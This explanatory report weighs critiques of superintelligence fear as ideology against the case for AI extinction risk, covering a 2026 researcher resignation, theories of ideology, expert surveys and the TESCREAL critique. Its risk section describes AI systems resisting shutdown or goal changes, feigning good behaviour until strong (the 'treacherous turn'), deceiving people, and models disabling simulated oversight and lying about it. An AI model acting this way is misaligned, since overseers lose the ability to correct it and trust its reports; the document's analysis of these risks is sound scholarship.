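# Critiques of superintelligence as an ideology, compared with the case for AI safety

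## What superintelligence, existential risk and ideology mean

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Several companies are trying to build one. Many AI researchers and some of those companies' leaders warn that it could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future.

Many critics reply that this warning is an ideology. They say that it descends from suspect movements, serves the companies that issue it, reflects the narrow group of people who hold it, or resembles a religion. Much of the public argument conflates whether the warning is an ideology with whether it is true. The answer to one question may bear on the other, but they are separate, because some of the charges could be right even if the warning is true, and refuting all of them would not show that it is true.

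### The dispute of September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the ...". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) put the thread's overnight audience at more than 100 million people.

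Colleagues backed Coxon, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Replying to Coxon, Hubinger gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of human extinction within the next decade and admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both said that current models pose no threat of extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Coxon fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

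Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. This time, politicians of left and right responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg attributed the difference partly to a change in the audience. By September, more than seven in ten Americans in two polls opposed a data centre near their home.

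The critics responded just as fast, with several complaints. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called the warnings "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Mark O'Connell wrote in The Irish Times that an investor might infer from such warnings that a product powerful enough to wipe out humanity must also be powerful enough, in the right hands, to make its owners much richer. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thought the probabilities were irrelevant. He argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate and that reporters had assumed the people who make the technology must know best.

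Other objections were more ordinary. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon produced no documents, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but accepted Coxon as a source on what people inside the two companies think.

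Coxon anticipated the charge of salesmanship ("This is not a marketing stunt"). He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, as he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is strong evidence against greed as his motive, but it doesn't weaken Seymour's argument. Seymour already grants that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and a sincere warning from someone with no shares can still raise the value of other people's shares.

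A month later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued the other side in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He separated three claims about the companies' motives that critics tend to blend: that they want to hype the product, to distract people from present harms, and to have regulators shut out smaller rivals. He judged all three clearly false.

### The terms of the warning

The idea of a machine more intelligent than its makers is much older than these companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), the source of this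 report's opening definition, and argued that an AI could become very capable without acquiring goals that people would endorse. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

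Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It is roughly an AI that performs as well as people across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed definition. Ball notes in Prospect that the usual definition takes the average human as its yardstick, that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman speaks of replacing a "median" human, and that enthusiasts tend to leave out empathy and emotional intelligence. Ball thinks this leaves an arbitrary mix of abilities that happen to be technically achievable and commercially useful. This is a fair objection to anyone who announces a date for AGI, since nobody can say for certain whether a vague target has been hit. It is a much weaker objection to Good's argument, which requires a machine to be good at designing machines but doesn't require it to have empathy.

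An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which billions of people live on but never again have a say in their own future, so Coxon's "kill us all" describes only one kind of existential catastrophe. A war that killed a large part of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

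"AI safety" can include work such as crash-testing driverless cars, but in the debate over superintelligence it means the research field and movement chiefly concerned with catastrophic and existential risk from AI. "AI ethics" means the research and advocacy chiefly concerned with present harms, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of labour. Many people care about both sets of problems, although the labels suggest otherwise. They disagree about which problems deserve the attention of legislators and the press, and about who counts as an expert. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, complains that news coverage presents industry insiders as authorities, whether they praise AI or fear it, and everyone else as sceptics.

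### Two senses of "ideology"

The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy introduced the word "ideology" at the end of the eighteenth century as the name of a science of ideas, meant to remedy muddled thinking. Napoleon turned it into an insult for intellectuals who opposed him. Its uses have since become so varied that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) opens by doubting whether they have any unity, but two senses matter most here.

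In the neutral sense, an ideology is a fairly coherent set of beliefs and values that shapes how people act politically. Liberalism and socialism are examples. AI safety probably has an ideology too, or several, and so does AI ethics. So do the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation.

In the critical sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs that distorts how people see the world and so helps to sustain unjust power. Most people who call the fear of superintelligence an ideology mean something like this. The critical sense is easy to confuse with the neutral one, in which an ideology is just a shared worldview. McGrath (2025) argues in *The Insidious Ambiguity of “Ideology”* that blending the word's meanings has produced a colloquial usage in which all thinking is ideological, and that this damages political discussion. In the AI debate,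 a critic might show that AI safety researchers share a worldview, which is true of any movement, and then treat this as proof that the worldview is a distortion.

### Three ways to criticise an ideology

The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished epistemic, functional and genetic critiques in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) briefly summarizes them.

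An epistemic critique faults how people form, spread or come to accept a belief. Suppose the police believe that Black motorists are more likely to carry illegal drugs. They stop more Black motorists, so they make more drug arrests among them, and then they cite those arrests as evidence for the belief. Fear can also spread through a faulty process. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more and more plausible just because they keep encountering it. Lichtenberg suspects that something similar helped Coxon's posts, but cautions that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one.

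A functional critique looks at what a belief does once people hold it, and above all at whether it helps sustain an unjust arrangement. In many offices, for example, people think it rude to discuss pay, which makes it easy for an employer to pay two people differently for the same work because neither finds out. A stronger version of the critique adds that the belief exists *because* it has this effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that claim needs a mechanism: either somebody spreads the belief on purpose, or some process lets useful beliefs survive while others fade. In the case of AI companies, it is much harder to show that people issue or publicise extinction warnings because they raise money than to show that the warnings help to raise money.

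A genetic critique criticizes the origin of a belief. For example, someone who has always thought breakfast is the most important meal of the day has good reason to feel less sure after learning that their family got the idea from a cereal maker's advertisements. The belief might still be true, and they would have to study nutrition to find out. How much a discreditable origin should count against a belief is a difficult question.

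These faults need not occur together. During an epidemic, a government may use the fact that the disease spreads in crowds to ban protests it already wanted to ban. The belief then serves power even though it is true. Morris, in *Knowledge and Ideology*, explains that functional critics can miss this because they study the causes and effects of beliefs and set aside what the beliefs are about. Morris borrows the philosopher Tommie Shelby's distinction between an illusion, where the content of a belief is defective, and false consciousness, where the defect lies in how someone holds it. Someone can therefore have false consciousness while holding a true belief. McGrath finds the same point in Marx and Engels, for whom the thinker's mistake is to imagine that his ideas are independent of his material circumstances.

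How much a critic has to prove depends on how many of these faults a belief needs to count as ideological. Morris mentions a strict reading of Marx that requires all three. By that standard, a critic who has shown that extinction warnings benefit the AI companies must still show the other two faults. If any one fault is enough, the charge is easier to prove but less damaging.

Buchanan and Levinson ask how critics who live inside a society can know that its ideologies have not distorted their judgement. Critics of AI safety have interests too. Anthropic owes O'Connell several thousand dollars under a settlement with authors over the training of its models, as O'Connell discloses in The Irish Times. This does not refute O'Connell's argument, just as Coxon's lack of equity does not prove Coxon's.

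### Marxist and conservative roots

Many of the charges against AI safety borrow from one of two older traditions, often without saying so.

Marx and Engels held that the ruling ideas of an age are the ideas of its ruling class. Later Marxists developed this into a theory that unequal societies last because people accept beliefs that make the existing order look natural or good, and so put up with it even though it works against them. Critics in this tradition look for two characteristic mistakes, presenting one group's interest as everyone's and treating something human beings chose as inevitable. In an essay in Prospect, Ball accuses Silicon Valley of the second mistake, treating technical advance as if it were a law of nature. Coxon, who raised the alarm that Ball criticizes, makes nearly the same complaint. In a passage that Forlini quotes, he asks his fellow researchers whether they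 should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

The conservative tradition of criticizing ideology begins with Napoleon, who in 1812 blamed the misfortunes of France on a "shadowy metaphysics" that ignored the human heart and the lessons of history. Conservatives in this tradition object to abstract schemes that clever people impose on practical life. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott described this as the "assimilation of politics to engineering". The American conservative Russell Kirk called ideology "inverted religion", and post-war writers on totalitarianism listed its symptoms: belief in a single cause behind every social problem, in special knowledge that dissenters lack, and in a promised land that activists can bring about on earth. McGrath traces this tradition in detail.

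People who are not conservatives can also make Oakeshott's conservative argument against reasoning detached from experience. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes it in rougher language, describing the insiders who exchange percentage estimates of extinction risk as a "strange niche community" that puts numbers on things nobody has any framework for estimating. It also warns left-leaning critics that the response "they're just trying to scare us" comes to them a little too easily.

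### The charges by type

The table below sorts the charges by Geuss's labels. A few charges fit more than one label, and for those the table lists only the most important one.

| Charge | Type | What a critic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of superintelligence descends from eugenics and utopian movements | Genetic | A real line of descent, and a reason why it discredits the goal today |
| Extinction warnings advertise the product and attract investment | Functional | That the warnings raise sales or valuations |
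| The warnings invite rules that favour the largest companies (regulatory capture) | Functional | That the companies seek such rules and gain from them |
| Attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms (the distraction hypothesis) | Functional | That one kind of concern displaces the other |
| A narrow social group has mistaken its own fears for humanity's | Epistemic | That the group's make-up has skewed its judgement, and that outsiders judge differently |
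| Fear of AI is a religion or a political cult | Epistemic | That believers protect the doctrine from contrary evidence |
| The danger is speculation, and the probabilities have no basis | Epistemic | That the evidence cannot support the confidence people place in it |

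## The case that advanced AI could end or disempower humanity

The main argument for extinction risk is that companies are building AI systems that are increasingly good at achieving goals, that nobody knows how to make sure those goals are the right ones, and that people could not stop a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals. The argument does not require an AI that hates people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set it out in five steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reduces it to two premises, one about what AI will be able to do and one about what it will aim at. A separate argument concerns people deliberately using AI to kill others.

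### The argument step by step

The case starts from the claim that a machine could be far better than any person at the skills that matter for gaining power, such as planning and persuasion. Häggström argues that evolution arrived at human intelligence through a slow, crude search, and that it would be bizarre if this search had happened to find the best mind possible. He also thinks each more capable model makes it harder to believe that only living things can be intelligent. It is much less certain when such machines might arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the Institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050.

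Goals are hard to specify. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Developers of modern AI have a further problem because they don't write a goal into the system. They train it on examples and feedback and hope it learns what they intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. In one experiment, people gave feedback on an AI system's answers, and the system became better at convincing them it was right without being right more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Nobody was harmed, but neither system had learned what its trainers meant to teach, and the trainers found out only because they could check the answers and move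 the coin.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued, roughly, that a very intelligent machine would notice if its goal was stupid or wicked. Häggström replies with the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips destroys humanity in the process. It could understand that people object and still carry on. Häggström's reply depends on a mind being able to recognise a moral truth without being moved by it. Philosophers still dispute whether that is possible, so he is right to present the orthogonality thesis as well supported but unproven.

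The argument relies most on instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any final goal makes certain intermediate goals useful. Suppose a company tells an AI to find a cure for a disease. The AI can't do that if somebody switches it off, and more money and computers would help. The same would be true if the company had told it to make paperclips or prove theorems. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who developed the idea, count self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources among these intermediate goals. They also include keeping the final goal unchanged, since an AI that let people alter its goal would be less likely to achieve its current one.

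Instrumental convergence applies much more strongly to some goals than to others. An AI booking a restaurant table gains nothing from acquiring vast resources. The danger comes from systems that plan far ahead to pursue open-ended goals, and Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of planning as a major focus of recent development.

Good's intelligence explosion would give people less time to notice and correct a mistake. Häggström thinks progress may become orders of magnitude faster once AI systems match people at AI research. The rest of the argument could still hold without an intelligence explosion. If AI improved slowly, people might still end up with systems they could not control, but they would probably get more warnings first.

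People who discover that a powerful AI has the wrong goal will try to switch it off or retrain it, and instrumental convergence implies that it will have a reason to resist. A system much better than people at strategy and persuasion would probably win. It might also avoid a confrontation by behaving well until it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". If that is possible, good behaviour in safety tests is weak evidence of good goals. Such a system would not need robots, because, as Häggström points out, it could deceive or persuade people into acting for it. Humanity might then die out because it was in the way, or because the AI had another use for the resources that people live on. People might also survive but have no say over their future.

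### Which steps evidence can test

Researchers can settle some of this by observation, including whether training produces unintended goals and whether AI is speeding up AI research. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are conceptual claims about what is compatible with a goal and what follows from having one, so no experiment on today's chatbots could refute them. Whether a real AI system has stable goals and acts on them over long periods is an empirical question.

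Nobody can safely test the last step of the argument, in which people lose to an advanced AI. Yudkowsky often compares it to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because both chess players start with the same pieces, while a new AI starts on computers that people own.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, is the closest thing to an official assessment. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". For this to happen, a system must be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. On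 the first condition, they write, "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but agents still lost track of long tasks.

That evidence stops in December 2025, when leading systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026 a preview of one Anthropic model could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

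Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some find human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report describes loss of control as a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Bengio is personally more worried than that, but the writing group also includes Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology". This is probably close to the strongest wording that people on both sides would accept.

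A more sceptical review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found most components of loss of control only weakly plausible. It warned that overestimating them could divert regulators from harms they can already measure, though it still recommended monitoring. Believers in the treacherous turn can answer that the evidence would look weak until late. Sceptics can fairly reply that a theory is very hard to refute if it says the danger will stay hidden.

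### Deliberate misuse

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without having any goals. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and misuse as a separate route, with biological weapons as a leading example. Few people know how to make a dangerous pathogen, but a chatbot that explained each step would increase that number, and custom-made DNA is getting cheaper and easier to obtain. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues used an AI system meant for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

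This route does not require superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It is still hard to tell how much practical obstacles would hinder an attacker.

Misuse is a less convincing route to extinction than AI with the wrong goals. Somebody would have to want to kill everyone, and even a pandemic that killed a billion people would leave most of humanity alive to recover. A hostile superintelligence might not leave survivors alone to rebuild. That may be why such AI is, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, the more prominent concern in the literature.

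### How sure the holders are

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, are close to certain that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow an AI more than they design it, that nobody chooses or understands the drives it ends up with, and that humanity won't get a second attempt if the first superintelligence has the wrong ones. They want governments to stop anyone from building one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk as above 95%.

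Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio regard the risk as substantial but far from certain. Hinton sees a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years if governments do not regulate it strongly, according to New Humanist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio speaking in 2023 of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists LeCun's figure as below 0.01%.

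Some people who have worked at AI companies are gloomier than Hinton. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates of about 50%, with no date attached, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ranking such estimates makes little sense because they differ in time frame, assumptions and outcome. The 10–25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, is the chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction.

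Much of the gap between Hinton's and Yudkowsky's estimates could come from moderate disagreements about single steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to be true. Someone who gives each a 60% chance, provided the earlier ones hold, would put the risk of catastrophe at about 13% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), while someone who gives each 95% would put it at about 81%. This shows how two people can accept the same argument and reach very different estimates, though Yudkowsky distrusts such calculations because people tend to underrate the later steps and forget other routes to the same outcome.

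### What surveys of experts show

The most quoted figure in the debate, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that each of the four versions of the extinction question had a median of 5% or 10%.

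A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents said 5% or more, which refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so a surplus of AI safety enthusiasts among the respondents can't explain the result.

The 5% figure is not a measurement of the risk, and researchers do not agree on it. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very large numbers. The result for people who had hardly considered the matter rules out one bias in the survey, but it also suggests that many of the answers were quick guesses by people who are expert in building AI and have no special skill in forecasting. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to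 take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already fear extinction.

The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When researchers asked the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard a similar question, the median answer was around 50%.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results when it wrote its FAQ. Other groups have since asked different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) let researchers name their greatest worry in their own words. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had experts rate 24 risks over three rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from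 AI* (2026) draws on a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers, summer 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | About 3% named existential risk |
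| Field | 111 AI researchers and engineers | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | How likely is a catastrophe by 2030 (for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses) if present practices continue? | Means of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, about 17% for misaligned AI |
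| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | How likely is it that AI kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100? | Median of 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

None of these results is a probability of extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so we can infer little about whether humanity will survive from the percentages from Saeri and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is much closer to extinction, but still well short of it. Its panel's answers depend heavily on how capable AI becomes. The institute defines "rapid" progress as AI that can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

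O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. But the figure measures priorities, and a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or lost jobs. They also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4%. They have a stronger objection to the 2023 survey, which is that asking people for a probability makes them produce one and hides how unsure they are. Their own sample is hardly safer from bias, since it is about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited.

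Field's results suggest that experts disagree about whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.3, close to strong disagreement, and academics averaged 2.9. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field infers that unfamiliarity with the argument contributes to scepticism about it. The reverse could easily be true, because people who find a worry convincing go and read about it. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers. Some respondents were both concerned and sceptical. While 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks are generally overstated, so roughly a fifth or more must have agreed with both.

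### The reply to the charge of ideology

People who believe in the danger say the worry is older than the AI companies accused of inventing it. Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener as well as Good. In 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about superintelligence and its risks for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). So nobody made up the danger to sell chatbots, though companies may now be using it for that purpose.

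Many of the believers also have no shares to protect. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Academics, politicians and campaigners signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside the executives, and Swoboda and colleagues stress that many of these people do not share the executives' interests. But even without shares, a researcher whose job and reputation depend on the danger has a reason to go on believing in it. Investors can have a reason to doubt it, and New Humanist notes that Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven AI regulation, has invested in a range of AI companies.

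Critics often tie the fear to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. But anyone who expects the danger within decades can worry about it without holding that view. Someone who is 20 today will be 44 in 2050, when the median expert expects AGI. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. Häggström wants to drop the label "long-term" for much the same reason. If superintelligence were two centuries away, however, the case for spending heavily on the risk now would have to rest on concern for people not yet born.

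## The charge that the goal of superintelligence descends from eugenics and utopian movements

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres attack the goal of building superintelligence, whereas most critics in this debate attack the fear of it. In their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, they ask why so many well-funded companies want to build AGI, and answer that the goal comes from seven overlapping movements with a common root in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. "TESCREAL" is an acronym of the movements' names.

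According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, reporting about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Their accusation of belonging to these movements concerns the people who founded the AGI companies, chose their goal and paid for it, not everyone who works on AI. Many AI researchers have never heard of the movements.

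### The seven movements

The letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared. The dates and people below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper.

| Movement | Beginnings | Central belief |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; an organised movement followed in the late 1980s | People should use technology to become far smarter, healthier and longer-lived, and eventually "posthuman" |
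| Extropianism | Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 | Free individuals and free markets can expand intelligence and life without limit |
| Singularitarianism | The word dates from 1991; Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005 | Self-improving AI will soon cause a break in human history, which Kurzweil expects in 2045 |
| Cosmism | Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010 | Posthuman and digital minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
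| Rationalism | Eliezer Yudkowsky started the blog LessWrong in 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, and good reasoning shows that AI matters enormously |
| Effective altruism | The Centre for Effective Altruism began in Oxford in 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Oxford philosophers developed it in the late 2010s | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

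"Rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong and has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes. The TESCREAL list mixes beliefs, such as longtermism, with communities, such as effective altruism, whose members hold differing beliefs. It may also be longer than necessary, since Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism.

### Descent, people and money

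Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and his followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when advances in genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation, by choice and without the state deciding who may have children. They count transhumanism as part of the second wave and doubt its supporters' claims that it is unrelated to the first.

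The critics' best evidence of descent is Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that humanity could "transcend itself" if it controlled the mechanisms of heredity, and who became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. This shows that a eugenicist popularised the word "transhumanism" and the ambition. It shows less about the modern movement, which historians usually trace to More's Extropians, as even Gleiberman (2023), a severe critic, acknowledges in *Effective Altruism*. Sterilising people by force is also morally very different from letting them choose to enhance themselves. Critics can reply that both projects assume some kinds of people are better than others, and that choices made under social pressure may not be very free.

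The links are much closer from the 1980s onwards because they involve the same people. Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and supplied many of the ideas behind longtermism. Yudkowsky, another Extropian, founded LessWrong and the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Some of the funding came through the same movements. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's backing for DeepMind after the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference on the coming of superintelligent AI. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud. Other links are looser. For example, Globaia's list of payments puts a $5.16 million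 grant to the Center for AI Safety under Elon Musk's company xAI because the centre's director advises xAI.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the movements inherited the prejudices of the first eugenicists, especially their preoccupation with IQ. They cite 1996 messages in which prominent Extropians ranked races by intelligence. They also cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested on people. Candidates with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and only those above 120 could have earned them. The scoring system is good evidence of snobbery about intelligence but weaker evidence of eugenics, because an organisation can overrate clever people without caring who has children.

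Gleiberman goes further than Gebru and Torres by calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She documents how closely the movement's longtermist projects match what Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others promoted around 2000, including space colonisation, superintelligent AI and prediction markets. She thinks transhumanists learned to talk about safety because undisguised enthusiasm had made them look like cranks. The continuity she finds is real, but a change of mind could explain the new emphasis as well as a change of tactics. Yudkowsky set out to build superintelligence and now wants governments to forbid it, which is hard to reconcile with a covert effort to promote it.

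### One worldview with two endings

Gebru and Torres describe hope of utopia and fear of extinction as "two sides of the same coin". Both begin with the belief that somebody will soon build a machine of almost unlimited power. People who hold this belief expect the machine to cure disease, abolish suffering and carry posthuman minds to the stars if it has the right goals, and to kill everyone if it has the wrong ones. They therefore have reason both to fear AGI and to build it before a less careful rival does. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres describes the conclusion they draw as a duty to build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under its makers' control.

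This account fits several people in the debate rather well. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls doom the "default outcome" of a misaligned AGI, but Bostrom wants people to build an aligned one. In 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, then founded xAI about three months later. The account fits Yudkowsky's call for a halt much less well, even if he still hopes for a posthuman future.

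Torres argues that even Yudkowsky's fear of AI is mostly about losing utopia. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a dangerous AI. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* explains this by the value of the far future. An all-out war between the United States and Russia might leave 3 billion survivors who could rebuild civilisation and eventually colonise space, whereas Yudkowsky expects AI to leave nobody. But a person who cared only about people alive today could make the same choice, because the war would kill about 5 billion of them and the AI would kill all 8 billion. Yudkowsky's argument depends far more on his near-certainty that the AI would kill everyone than on any love of posthumans.

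*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the TESCREAL argument to race. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, it argues that the "humanity" AGI is meant to liberate does not really include Black people and other marginalised groups. This is a reason to care about the lineage even if nobody in AI wants to revive eugenics, because companies that promise a machine aligned with human values have to decide whose values to use, and founders who rank people by intelligence may decide badly.

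### What Gebru and Torres would build instead

Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-scoped" systems, which have a defined purpose, and to stop trying to build machines that can do everything. Engineers can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but nobody can write an equivalent test for a system that is supposed to do any task in any circumstances. Their example of such a system is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to perform tasks such as summarising academic papers and solving maths problems. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

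They add that general systems need a great deal of energy and enormous datasets, which developers rarely examine properly. They think the language of existential safety makes matters worse because it lets a company present itself as humanity's guardian while selling unsafe products.

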